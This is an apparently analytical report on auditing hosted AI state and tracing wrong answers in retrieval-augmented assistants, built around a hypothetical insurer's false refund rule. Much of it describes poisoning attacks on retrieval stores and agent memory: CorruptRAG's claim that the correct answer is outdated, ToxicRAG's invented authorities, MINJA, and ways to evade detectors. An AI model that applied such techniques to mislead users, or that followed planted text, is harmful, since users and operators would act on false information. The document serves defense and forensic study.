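An insurer that logged the original conversation knows what went into the compaction but not what the compacted item retains. It can test whether the refund terms survived by sending the item back with document search turned off and asking about them. OpenAI's sample code does something similar, compacting a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asking for the destination city.

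If the model repeats the false rule and the customer's own messages don't contain it, the compacted conversation probably does. If the model doesn't repeat the rule, that is weaker evidence that the rule is absent, because a differently worded question might still elicit it. The insurer could strengthen the test by asking several versions of the question, and by putting the same questions to a compacted conversation that never included the false rule.

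It may be simpler to discard the item and rebuild the conversation from the log with the correct policy text. The model would lose its earlier reasoning, which matters little for a refund question but could set back an agent that has worked on a claim for hours. The insurer would also have to supply again any tools a developer added during the conversation, because automatic compaction stores their definitions in the encrypted item.

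Rebuilding is impossible without a readable log, and operators can easily delete theirs. OpenAI suggests dropping everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller and faster. An operator that does this to its only copy of the conversation loses the policy passages and the assistant's earlier answers. Keeping the full log elsewhere prevents this loss and still lets the operator shorten the request.

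If OpenAI stores the conversation, the operator may not even have an encrypted copy of the reasoning. In July 2025, a developer who asked for one was told in an error message that OpenAI doesn't provide encrypted content for stored responses (*Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*). OpenAI now lists encrypted reasoning among the optional fields for conversations, so the restriction may have changed.

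In Anthropic's event reference for Managed Agents, a compaction event has only an ID and a time, so it shows when compaction happened but not what was kept. The events that mark the model's thinking are limited in the same way. The timing can still be useful. If the agent read the false policy before a compaction and repeated the rule afterwards without opening the policy or a memory file again, the compacted summary is the most likely source.

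### Web pages that the operator can read only in part

An assistant that searches the web may take a false refund rule from a page the insurer has never seen. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the search query and, for each result, the page's address, its title and when the site last updated it. The page text that the model receives is encrypted. The operator has to send it back unchanged in later requests, or Anthropic will reject them.

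A citation includes up to 150 characters from the page, or about 25 words. That could be enough to show a sentence promising a refund, but not the exception in the next sentence.

The insurer can visit the address, but the page may have changed by the time a customer complains. If the site was last updated after the date in the log, the insurer knows the text may be different. A malicious site could also show one version to AI services and another to human visitors. Downloading every cited page as soon as the answer arrives would solve the problem of later changes, but a malicious site could still give the insurer a different version.

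In newer versions of the tool, Claude by default writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter its input, which reduces cost. As a result, the list of results may include pages whose text the model never read. An operator can turn filtering off so that every result enters the model's input in full, but it then pays for the extra tokens. The operator can instead run its own web search and pass the pages to Claude in the search-result format that operators use for their own documents, which leaves the full text in the operator's log.

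### Whether the benefits require secrecy

The best argument for letting providers manage hidden state is that it can make models much more capable. OpenAI's main example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the benchmark's standard harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 percent and produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

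The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The post gives no separate scores for the two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

A newer test by the benchmark's organizers strengthens the case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a harness that carries forward the model's visible notes with one that preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with visible notes and 98.6 percent with preserved hidden reasoning, while the cost fell from $26,098 to $17,332. The games weren't public, and the test didn't depend on OpenAI's measurements.

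Neither test shows that the state has to be unreadable. The gains come from giving the model its earlier work, and it would receive the same input if OpenAI also let the operator read that work. Measuring the value of secrecy itself would require comparing identical reasoning in readable and encrypted form. OpenAI's post explains why a model should keep its reasoning but gives no reason for hiding it from developers. A commercial motive is plausible, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning.

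Encryption lets OpenAI continue a conversation without storing it, because the operator holds the encrypted item. If the provider also rejects altered data, as Anthropic does with web results, an attacker who breaks into the operator's database can't change that data unnoticed. But a readable copy with a signature would protect equally well against tampering, and the operator could store that too.

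Hosted state also saves engineering work. OpenAI's launch post for the Agents API quotes a customer whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it adopted the API. The customer also credits the API's support for subagents with a large speed improvement. The post doesn't describe the evaluation, so the quote is weak evidence about hidden state. OpenAI notes that the Codex harness is open source, so an auditor can read how it manages a model's input, but the code doesn't show what a particular compaction kept from a customer's conversation.

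Mozilla.ai accepts that the performance gains are real but objects that developers can't inspect the state behind them or translate it for another provider's model. It argues that a plain-text handover can preserve the model's conclusions but not the reasoning it had built up. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing Otari, an open-source tool for managing models and agents that competes with the providers' own services.

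Mozilla.ai's argument is sound for encrypted reasoning and compaction, but it goes too far in warning that developers can't easily query, edit or export particular facts from memory in general. Anthropic's and Microsoft's services let operators list and edit individual memories, and Anthropic's also records who changed them. Mozilla.ai's remark that ARC Prize excludes provider-specific settings from verified scores is also out of date, because ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

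Mozilla.ai recommends treating the provider's state as a temporary way to improve performance and keeping the authoritative record elsewhere. The insurer could log every message, tool result and retrieved passage in its own software while the provider keeps the hidden reasoning. It could also tell the agent to record the policy terms it relies on in a readable file. The agent might leave out something that influenced its answer, but if the file contained a false refund rule, an employee could start investigating there.

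## Experiments that poison a retrieval store

A false refund rule in the insurer's store does harm only if the search returns it and the model follows it. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often that happens by planting false texts in document collections and asking the questions those texts target. Their usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the model gives the attacker's answer. This rate shows how vulnerable a system is, but it doesn't show how easily an operator could find the planted text afterwards, because the researchers already knew which text they had planted.

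### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named the two hurdles the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Let D be the clean collection, P the planted text, Q the question and R the answer the attacker wants. Let E(Q) be the k texts that the search returns once P has joined D. An attack then needs both of these:

Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q)

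Generation: LLM(Q, E(Q)) = R

The attack success rate over M questions is

(1/M) × Σ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ)) = Rᵢ],

where 𝟙 is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

When preparing their texts, Zou and colleagues checked only that the model gave the false answer with P as its sole source. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the stricter condition above, which requires the model to give the false answer even when the search also returns genuine texts.

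Neither condition is enough by itself. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons, the planted texts only repeated the question. The search returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3 percent of questions. Another method produced texts aimed only at the model. The search never returned them, and the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time.

The success rate is therefore roughly the rate at which the search returns the planted passage multiplied by the rate at which the model then gives the false answer. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted plainly written false passages, and the search returned the one planted for the question about 61.5 percent of the time. In those cases the model gave the false answer 52.1 percent of the time. The product is 32 percent, close to the measured success rate of 32.8 percent.

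### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in three benchmark collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from the web). The search used Contriever, an embedding model that anyone can download, and returned five texts. With PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, the attack succeeded on 97 percent of questions for Natural Questions, 99 percent for HotpotQA and 91 percent for MS-MARCO. Success rates across eight models ranged from 88 to 99 percent, although the attacker knew neither the collection's contents nor the embedding model.

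These numbers made the attack famous, but the set-up favored the attacker. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five texts that reached the model were false, so it had almost no genuine text to weigh against them. When Zhang and colleagues limited the same attack to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52 and 69 percent, depending on the model.

The CorruptRAG attack uses one poisoned text per question, which asserts the false answer and describes the correct one as out of date. With GPT-4o-mini, its two versions succeeded on 97 and 95 percent of questions from the Natural Questions collection, even though four of the five retrieved texts were usually genuine. Across four OpenAI models and all three collections, success ranged from 84 to 98 percent. Changing the embedding model lowered success by a few points at most, to 89 percent in the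 worst case, and returning 30 texts instead of five made little difference. An operator therefore can't count on spotting an attack by a large number of suspicious documents, or on a majority of genuine texts preventing a false answer.

The attacks described so far need at least one text for every question. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack meant to produce the same response, such as a link to a malicious website or a refusal to answer, to many unrelated questions. The researchers grouped similar questions and wrote one text for each group. In the main test, they targeted 500 questions by adding 100 texts to collections of 3.7 to 47.8 million. Success averaged 81.2 percent with Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The paper also reports success above 90 percent when 100 texts targeted as many as 2,000 questions, but that test used HotpotQA, the dataset on which the attack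 worked best.

The success rate also depended on the attack's goal. On HotpotQA, with five texts retrieved, it was about 85 percent for refusals but 46 to 57 percent for making the model issue harmful computer commands. UniC-RAG needs a copy of the embedding model because it adjusts each text until that model places it close to its group of questions. Geng and colleagues consider this realistic because many of the best embedding models are open, and they leave closed models to future work.

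*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest single-text attack, which presents the false answer as a recent change that several invented authorities confirm. In tests with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86 to 91 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent from HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent from MS-MARCO.

The two higher results are a poor guide to a real store. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false. The MS-MARCO result is a better guide because that collection had 9,139 genuine passages. The search returned a planted text for 66 percent of the MS-MARCO questions, so nearly every such retrieval must have led to a wrong answer.

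Lu and colleagues also report that ToxicRAG matched or beat every rival, including CorruptRAG, with margins of up to 11 points. That ranking is uncertain because, with 100 questions per test, none of the margins reaches two standard errors, and the attacks weren't all tested on the same questions. ToxicRAG also scored 88 percent in the main results for Natural Questions but 71 percent in a later comparison of embedding models, under nominally identical settings. The study is still further evidence that one text can be enough, at least against small models.

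### How the design of the system changes the result

Until 2026, researchers tested these attacks almost entirely on systems that search once and then answer. Korn compared that design with three others. The experiment used GPT-5-mini throughout, with 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and 921 questions for which the ordinary search found a correct passage. Each attack planted one text per question.

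In the agentic design, the model decides what to search for and can search again. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one retrieved passage and then argue about the answer. In the recursive design, the model writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages on the topic. Both success columns below count only questions the system answered correctly before the attack.

| Design | Correct answers from a clean store | Success of a plain false passage, once retrieved | Success of a CorruptRAG passage |
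|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agentic design almost halves the attack's success without losing accuracy, but a typical answer takes 11.0 seconds instead of 6.4. Korn suggests that further searches let the model find other sources that support the correct answer. But repeated searching may also expose the model to more of the attacker's wording. The agentic system repeated characteristic phrases from the planted text in 63 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 34 percent for the single-search system.

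It's less clear why the recursive design does best. The model may compare sources better, or the false passage may matter less among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn's experiment can't separate the two explanations. A typical answer from this design took 79.5 seconds. The debate result is hard to interpret because Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even with a clean store. The original version used different models and reportedly performed much better.

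Korn also asked why CorruptRAG texts beat plain false ones. The gap could come from wording that persuades the model or from wording that ranks higher in the search. To isolate persuasion, Korn compared the two attacks on the questions for which the search returned both texts:

content effect = success of CorruptRAG − success of the plain passage, on those questions

retrieval effect = total gap − content effect

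The content effect accounted for 32.2 points of the 50.2-point gap in the single-search system and 30.2 of the 34.5 points in the agentic system. A better search ranking would therefore leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage intact.

An insurer's assistant would seldom warn users that two passages disagree about refunds. An automated judge found that the single-search system gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction in 7.5 percent of cases, and the agentic system did so in 14.9 percent. Korn checked a sample of these labels by hand and found that about half were wrong, so the true rates are probably near 4 and 7 percent.

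The model matters too, though the evidence is patchy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was usually a little harder to mislead than GPT-4o-mini, but the attack still succeeded at least 84 percent of the time. Korn cites an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Claude resisted much better than others. None of these document-store experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may weigh conflicting sources better than GPT-5-mini does.

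Success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable because the studies count success differently. Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's answer, which could include answers that mentioned it only to reject it. Their manual check changed the PoisonedRAG results by at most eight points. Korn excluded answers that also gave the correct information.

### Defenses and their errors

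Zhang and colleagues tried four defenses against CorruptRAG on Natural Questions. Rephrasing the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97 to 91 percent. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the retrieved text made almost no difference, since the planted text contains claims rather than instructions. Supplying additional correct material cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69 to 14 percent but left CorruptRAG's at about 80.

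They also had a language model look for planted texts. It caught 95 percent of those that contained open instructions but only 10 percent of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean texts. A flagged text was therefore less likely to be from CorruptRAG than an unflagged one. At the same error rate, a scan of the insurer's 190,000 chunks would flag about 38,000 clean ones and probably miss the planted text.

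Filtering the search results did much better in tests by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their FilterRAG has a smaller model draft an answer from each retrieved text separately. It then calculates

density = occurrences of words that match the question or the draft answer ÷ number of different words in the text

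and discards any text above a threshold. The idea is that an attacker has to pack in words from the question to rank highly and words from the false answer to persuade the model.

On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, the filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82.4 to 9.0 percent. This is close to the 5.0 percent rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer even with a clean store. Accuracy recovered to 84.0 percent, compared with 85.1 percent with a clean store. A second version, which uses machine learning to combine several signals, reduced the attack's success rate to 6.0 percent, with 84.9 percent accuracy.

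The threshold has to be right, as the results for MS-MARCO with GPT-4 show:

| Threshold | Planted share of the texts that remain | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

Edemacu and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays within 0.2 points of a clean system, but that is their best case. With Llama 3 on HotpotQA, accuracy was 53.6 percent with FilterRAG and 66.5 percent with a clean store.

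The test conditions also limit what an operator can infer. The researchers tested only PoisonedRAG, and they made exactly half of the retrieved texts false. In the insurer's store nearly every text is genuine, and policies often repeat words such as "cancel" and "refund", so the filter might remove a clause the customer needs. It might also let the false rule through if the attacker changed a few words of a real policy and kept its style.

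Such a filter belongs between the search and the model, and in a hosted tool the provider's software controls that step. An insurer using OpenAI's store could instead run the direct search itself, filter the results and write the model's input, but it would then give up the built-in tool.

Checks at upload have received far less study. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and found that 42 begin by planting content in the store. Of 56 papers on defenses, only four cover defenses that act mainly at that point, for example by verifying where a document came from.

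### Poisoning an agent's memory

An attacker may not need to upload anything if the assistant writes its own memories. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user asks questions that lead an agent to save misleading records. When another user later asks about a related subject, the agent retrieves those records and follows them. The two conditions for documents still apply, but the agent must first store the false text.

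In MINJA's reported results, agents stored the malicious records more than 95 percent of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites these figures but objects that the tests mostly used idealized or controlled settings.

One such condition is that users share a memory. If a service keeps each customer's memories separate, as Microsoft's typically does, a malicious customer can't use MINJA to poison another customer's memories. The MINJA paper recommends isolating memories and authenticating users.

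Another simplification is to assume that an agent saves the full text it reads. Commercial memory services usually save only extracted facts, so the false text may never reach the store. *MemPoison* (May 2026) presents an attack designed to survive this extraction and reports that it still works against two common defenses, paraphrasing and a filter for unnatural text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier attack through malicious web pages because it needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by removing duplicates.

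The best numbers on current agents come from a July benchmark with the same name as the May paper. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that were 91 to 97 percent accurate with clean memories. With poisoned memories and no defense, 55 to 67 percent of their responses shifted toward what the attacker wanted. Cleaning the memories reduced the overall rate to 27.3 percent, while accuracy on clean tasks stayed at 93.0 percent. With this defense, 8.4 percent of the easiest attacks still succeeded, compared with 37.0 percent of the hardest.

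In this benchmark, memories from tools or other agents caused more harm than memories from users. The insurer faces this problem when an agent looks up a falsified policy and saves what it reads. Keeping a separate memory for each customer doesn't help here, because one false document can enter the memory of every customer whose question retrieves it.

Making an assistant remember less would reduce the risk of poisoning but also make the assistant less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that aggressive saving and retrieval of memories improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, only partly protect against memory poisoning.

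### What the results mean for a hosted store

The document experiments used collections that the researchers indexed themselves, not a provider's hosted store. Lu and colleagues say that they planted no documents in a commercial deployment. But many of the experiments called commercial models, so the results about the generation condition should carry over fairly well to hosted systems built on similar models. The retrieval results are less certain to carry over, because a hosted service may use a closed embedding model, rewrite the question, match keywords and rerank the results.

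Every experiment also assumes the attacker can add text to the store. Zou and colleagues suggest an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a system collects, or working inside the company. Korn adds shared document folders and compromised data sources. An outsider can't edit the insurer's private collection of policies the way they could edit Wikipedia, so the most likely routes are a dishonest employee, a stolen API key, or a feature that lets customers upload files. If the insurer keeps its policies in a hosted store, the attacker needs only permission to upload and doesn't have to break into the provider.

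Hosting could lower the risk in two ways. A closed embedding model should hinder attacks that need a copy of the model, such as UniC-RAG, though CorruptRAG works without one. Hosting can also make agentic search easier to adopt, as it does on AWS. If Korn's result holds for hosted agentic search, adopting it could lower the risk more than any of the defenses Zhang and colleagues tried against CorruptRAG.

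Hosting the store with a provider could also raise the risk, because a stolen key may work from anywhere, while a database inside the company's network gives an intruder another barrier to cross. None of these studies compared a hosted store with one the operator runs, so the net effect is unknown, but write access to the store probably matters more than ownership of the servers.

The insurer's case is worse than the success rates suggest. The researchers added a false text to a collection that still contained the true one, but the attacker here altered the policy itself. Limiting each search to the customer's own policy also excludes other policies that might contradict the false rule. Even an agentic system would have nothing to check the rule against unless the insurer also let it search a master copy of the standard terms.

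Removing the limit would make the false rule less likely to reach the model, but customers would then get answers based on other people's policies. A separate, tightly controlled collection of standard terms would be safer, since the attacker would have to alter both it and the original store.

Some designs that make poisoning less likely to succeed also make it harder to investigate. A single search leaves one list of 20 chunks to examine. An agentic system may leave a list for each of several rewritten questions, and the recursive system in Korn's tests had about 2,600 passages available for each answer. If the insurer adopts either design, it should log every search and every passage the model opens so that it can explain the wrong answers that remain.

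## Experiments that trace a wrong answer back to its source

Once the insurer knows that its assistant promised a refund that none of its policies offer, it has to find the stored text responsible. Researchers call this traceback, and four recent methods do it or something similar. The best of them find nearly all the planted text in tests, but the tests assume access that an operator using a hosted store may not have.

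### RAGForensics: judging passages one at a time

A straightforward approach is to have a language model check the retrieved passages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call their version RAGForensics. It starts from a user's question and the wrong answer that the user reported:

1. Search the store for the k passages that rank highest for the question.
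2. Show each passage to a judging model, along with the question and the wrong answer. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that the judge flags and search again without them.
4. Stop when the judge has cleared k passages.

Repeating the search matters because planted texts that ranked just below the top k would otherwise move up and restore the false answer. The formal goal is to choose a set of texts S whose removal from the collection D minimizes

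(1/M) × Σ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D − S)) = Rᵢ],

where E(Qᵢ, D − S) is what the search returns for question Qᵢ after the removal, and Rᵢ is the reported wrong answer. This is the attack success rate that remains. Emptying the store would minimize it too, so a useful method must also leave clean texts alone.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. They collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. For each question, they planted five texts and the search returned five. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the texts. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4 to 2.7 percent of the clean ones.

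Removing the flagged texts stopped the false answers on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but 6 to 12 percent remained on HotpotQA. The system then answered only 40 to 84 percent of the questions correctly, because removing a false text doesn't supply a true one. The insurer would face the same problem because the attacker altered the policy itself, so the insurer would have to upload the genuine policy as well as delete the false one.

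Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks that assumed the attacker knew how RAGForensics works. One added a sentence to the planted text claiming that the text would induce the correct answer, and the other put the correct answer itself in the planted text. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7 percent of the planted texts and flagged at most 4.3 percent of the clean ones.

### RAGOrigin: scoring responsibility

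RAGForensics did much worse in a later test. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54 to 87 percent of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. After everything it flagged was removed, the attacks still succeeded on 55 to 97 percent of questions across five collections. The researchers attribute the failure to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the judging model. Much of the same team developed RAGForensics, so a careless reimplementation is an unlikely explanation.

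The team's new method, RAGOrigin, replaces the judge's verdict with a score. It first decides how many texts to examine. It ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into batches of k texts, and has the model answer the question from each batch alone. It stops when as many batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer as have reproduced it. If k is five and the first two batches reproduce the answer but the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines 20 texts.

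It then calculates three numbers for each text u:

ES(u) = similarity between the embeddings of the question and the text

SC(u) = average log probability of the question's tokens, given the text

GC(u) = average log probability of the wrong answer's tokens, given the text and the question

ES and SC reflect how closely a text matches the question, and GC reflects how strongly it supports the wrong answer. Because the three use different scales, RAGOrigin converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the texts under examination. The responsibility score is the mean:

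RS(u) = [z(ES) + z(SC) + z(GC)] ÷ 3

RAGOrigin uses a clustering algorithm to split the texts into two groups by score, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. An operator doesn't need the hosted model's internals, because a small open model can calculate SC and GC. Accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97 percent or higher even when that model had only half a billion parameters.

The main tests covered nine attacks and five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1 percent of the planted texts and flagged at most 3 percent of the clean ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-center GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

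The researchers then gave attackers full knowledge of the method. They added a genuine passage to each planted text, or poison aimed at another question, or characters chosen to lower SC and GC. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed almost none of these texts and flagged at most 4 percent of the clean ones. ES is hard to evade because a text that matches the question less closely is also less likely to reach the model. In another test, which resembles the insurer's case, the attacker deleted every text containing the correct answer, and RAGOrigin missed at most 2 percent of the planted texts.

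RAGOrigin's clustering always produces two groups, so it flags at least one text even if none is false, a weakness these numbers don't reflect. The paper therefore suggests first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its training. This check identified 97 percent of errors unrelated to poisoning. It would help the insurer less, because the model has no access to the insurer's refund terms without the documents. If the model had misread a genuine clause, the check would still attribute the error to the documents.

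Someone could also report correct answers as wrong to trick the operator into deleting genuine documents. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review the method's results before the operator deletes anything.

RAGOrigin also needs access to more passages than those that reached the model. When the researchers restricted it to the top five, it missed 35 to 80 percent of the planted texts in six of the nine attacks, probably because planted texts often filled all five places and the clustering had to put some of them in the clean group. The insurer's search returns 19 chunks from one policy, most of them genuine, which should make this failure less likely.

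### RAGCharacter: finding the exact words

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole passages, so an employee still has to find the false sentence in an 800-token chunk. RAGCharacter, which Cui and Liu (2026) describe in *Needle-in-RAG*, looks for the specific words that caused the wrong answer. It uses a log from the time of the answer instead of searching the store. The log contains the retrieved passages, the complete input, the position of each passage in that input, and the answer.

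The software hides part of the logged input, runs the model again, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It narrows the search in stages:

1. If a passage contains the wrong answer word for word, hide those words in the highest-ranked such passage.
2. If the wrong answer persists, hide up to five passages, one at a time, and select the one whose absence weakens the answer most.
3. Within that passage, hide up to five sentences one at a time, then up to 12 shorter phrases.
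4. Halve the best phrase up to six times, stopping at four characters.

A full round takes about 30 to 36 model calls, counting one or two per halving and a final check. The insurer's 19 chunks total 15,200 tokens, so a round can use up to 550,000 input tokens. The method allows three rounds, but the first stage often resolves the case with a single call.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six models on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They measured how well the marked text matched the planted text:

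overlap = characters in both ÷ characters in either

Average overlap on Natural Questions was 84 to 97 percent, depending on the attack, and at most 13 percent of the marked characters were wrong. On MS-MARCO, overlap was 67 to 94 percent, and up to 23 percent of the marked characters were wrong. Overlap also varied by model, falling to between 53 and 66 percent with GPT-4o-mini on MS-MARCO for four of the five attacks.

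These scores cover only answers that matched a false answer in a retrieved passage, which favors a method that begins by looking for such matches. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88 to 97 percent of the poisoned questions, so its results are based on few cases.

The insurer would have to change the default settings. Its assistant answers in full sentences that probably don't repeat the policy's wording, so the word-for-word stage is likely to fail. The next stage would then test only five of the 19 chunks and could miss the false one. A larger problem is that the false rule probably appears in two overlapping chunks. If the software hides only one, the model can still use the rule from the other, so neither chunk looks responsible. The insurer should test all 19 chunks and hide every copy of a suspect sentence at once.

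An attacker could exploit the same weakness by repeating the false rule in several places. Cui and Liu leave adaptive attackers for future work. They also warn that their results apply to the logged input and might not hold after a new search, a rebuilt index or different chunk boundaries.

### TRACE: screening before the answer

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all start after someone has noticed a wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which screens the retrieved passages before the model answers and needs no information about the answer the attacker wants. When several planted texts promote the same answer, they tend to share influential words, and TRACE relies on this pattern.

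For each token in a passage, TRACE calculates

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂,

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The influence is large if a small change to the token would greatly change how likely the model is to produce that phrase.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and, in its balanced setting, keeps those that occur in at least four passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of y. If the same word from the phrase is among the three most influential tokens in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

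The researchers tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG, using six small open models and five planted texts per question. The balanced setting caught 88 percent of attacks in tests with three of the models and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean searches. A more sensitive setting caught over 90 percent in nearly all tests. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70 percent of the time on HotpotQA. TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 17 for RAGForensics on the same models.

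Even 13 percent is a high false alarm rate when attacks are rare. If one search in 1,000 retrieves planted texts, the balanced setting would raise about 131 false alarms and 0.9 real ones per 1,000 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen, with further checks on whatever it flags.

False alarms increase with more passages because more of them share words by chance. The rate rose to 58 percent with ten passages and 85 percent with 20, about the number the insurer's search returns. It also rose to 39 percent in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, since TRACE can detect that passages agree but can't tell whether they are right.

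Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts, but their results suggest that attackers could easily evade TRACE by planting fewer texts. With one planted text among five passages, the balanced setting caught only 10 percent of attacks. They reply that planting fewer texts also weakens the attack, which is true of PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG needs only one text per question. The insurer's false rule, which appears in two chunks, would probably also fall below the threshold of four.

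### What the methods need from a hosted store

None of the four papers tested a provider's hosted store, so the last two columns of this table are inferred from OpenAI's and Google's documentation. "Not at all" means the documentation describes no way to get the item.

| Need | Methods that need it | OpenAI hosted store | Google File Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten query, to repeat the original search | RAGForensics, RAGOrigin | By default | Not at all |
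| A search the operator can run directly | RAGForensics, RAGOrigin | On request | Not at all |
| Ranked results below the top-k | RAGForensics, RAGOrigin | On request, up to 50 results in all | Not at all |
| Similarity scores | RAGOrigin | On request | Not at all |
| Text of the full collection | RAGForensics, RAGOrigin | On request, one file at a time | Not at all |
| Exact chunks the search returned | RAGCharacter, TRACE | On request | Not at all for typed text |
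| Complete original input | RAGCharacter | Not at all | Not at all |
| Model internals | TRACE | Not at all | Not at all |

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin assume access to the full collection, but both examine only the highest-ranked part of it. After each round, RAGForensics needs a search that skips individual chunks, which OpenAI doesn't offer. The insurer can instead request 50 results and work down the list, which is equivalent if the ranker scores each chunk separately. Fifty results would also have covered many of RAGOrigin's investigations, which typically examined a few dozen texts. But at 20 chunks per batch, 50 results fill only two batches.

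OpenAI's scores may not be the plain embedding similarity that RAGOrigin uses, because OpenAI's search can also match keywords and rerank the results. The paper didn't test RAGOrigin with other scores in place of embedding similarity.

RAGCharacter needs the complete input, which OpenAI's software assembles. The insurer could build its own input from the logged chunks and send it to the same model. Before hiding any chunks, it should check that this input reproduces the false promise. If it doesn't, the missing instructions or conversation may have mattered, and the insurer would learn little from hiding chunks one by one.

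TRACE has the hardest requirement to meet because calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights. An operator could run it on an open model instead, but words that influence that model might not influence the hosted one. Even if the insurer ran its own database, it would still need the weights of the model that wrote the answer.

### Tracing the refund rule with the retrieved chunks logged

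Suppose the insurer uses OpenAI's hosted store and has saved the search results with every answer. When the complaint arrives in the sixth week, an employee opens the record and finds the customer's question, the rewritten queries, all 19 chunks and the promise of a refund.

The insurer can start by giving RAGForensics's judging model each chunk, along with the question and the promised refund, and asking whether the chunk is meant to induce that answer. If the false rule is in two overlapping chunks, the model should flag both. At the highest error rate in the original tests, 2.7 percent, it would also flag 0.5 of the 17 genuine chunks on average. The employee would then read two or three chunks instead of 19.

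Next, the insurer tests whether the rule caused the promise. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the insurer runs the question ten times with all 19 chunks and ten times with every copy of the suspect sentence hidden. If the promise appears nine times in the first set and never in the second, the sentence is very probably the cause.

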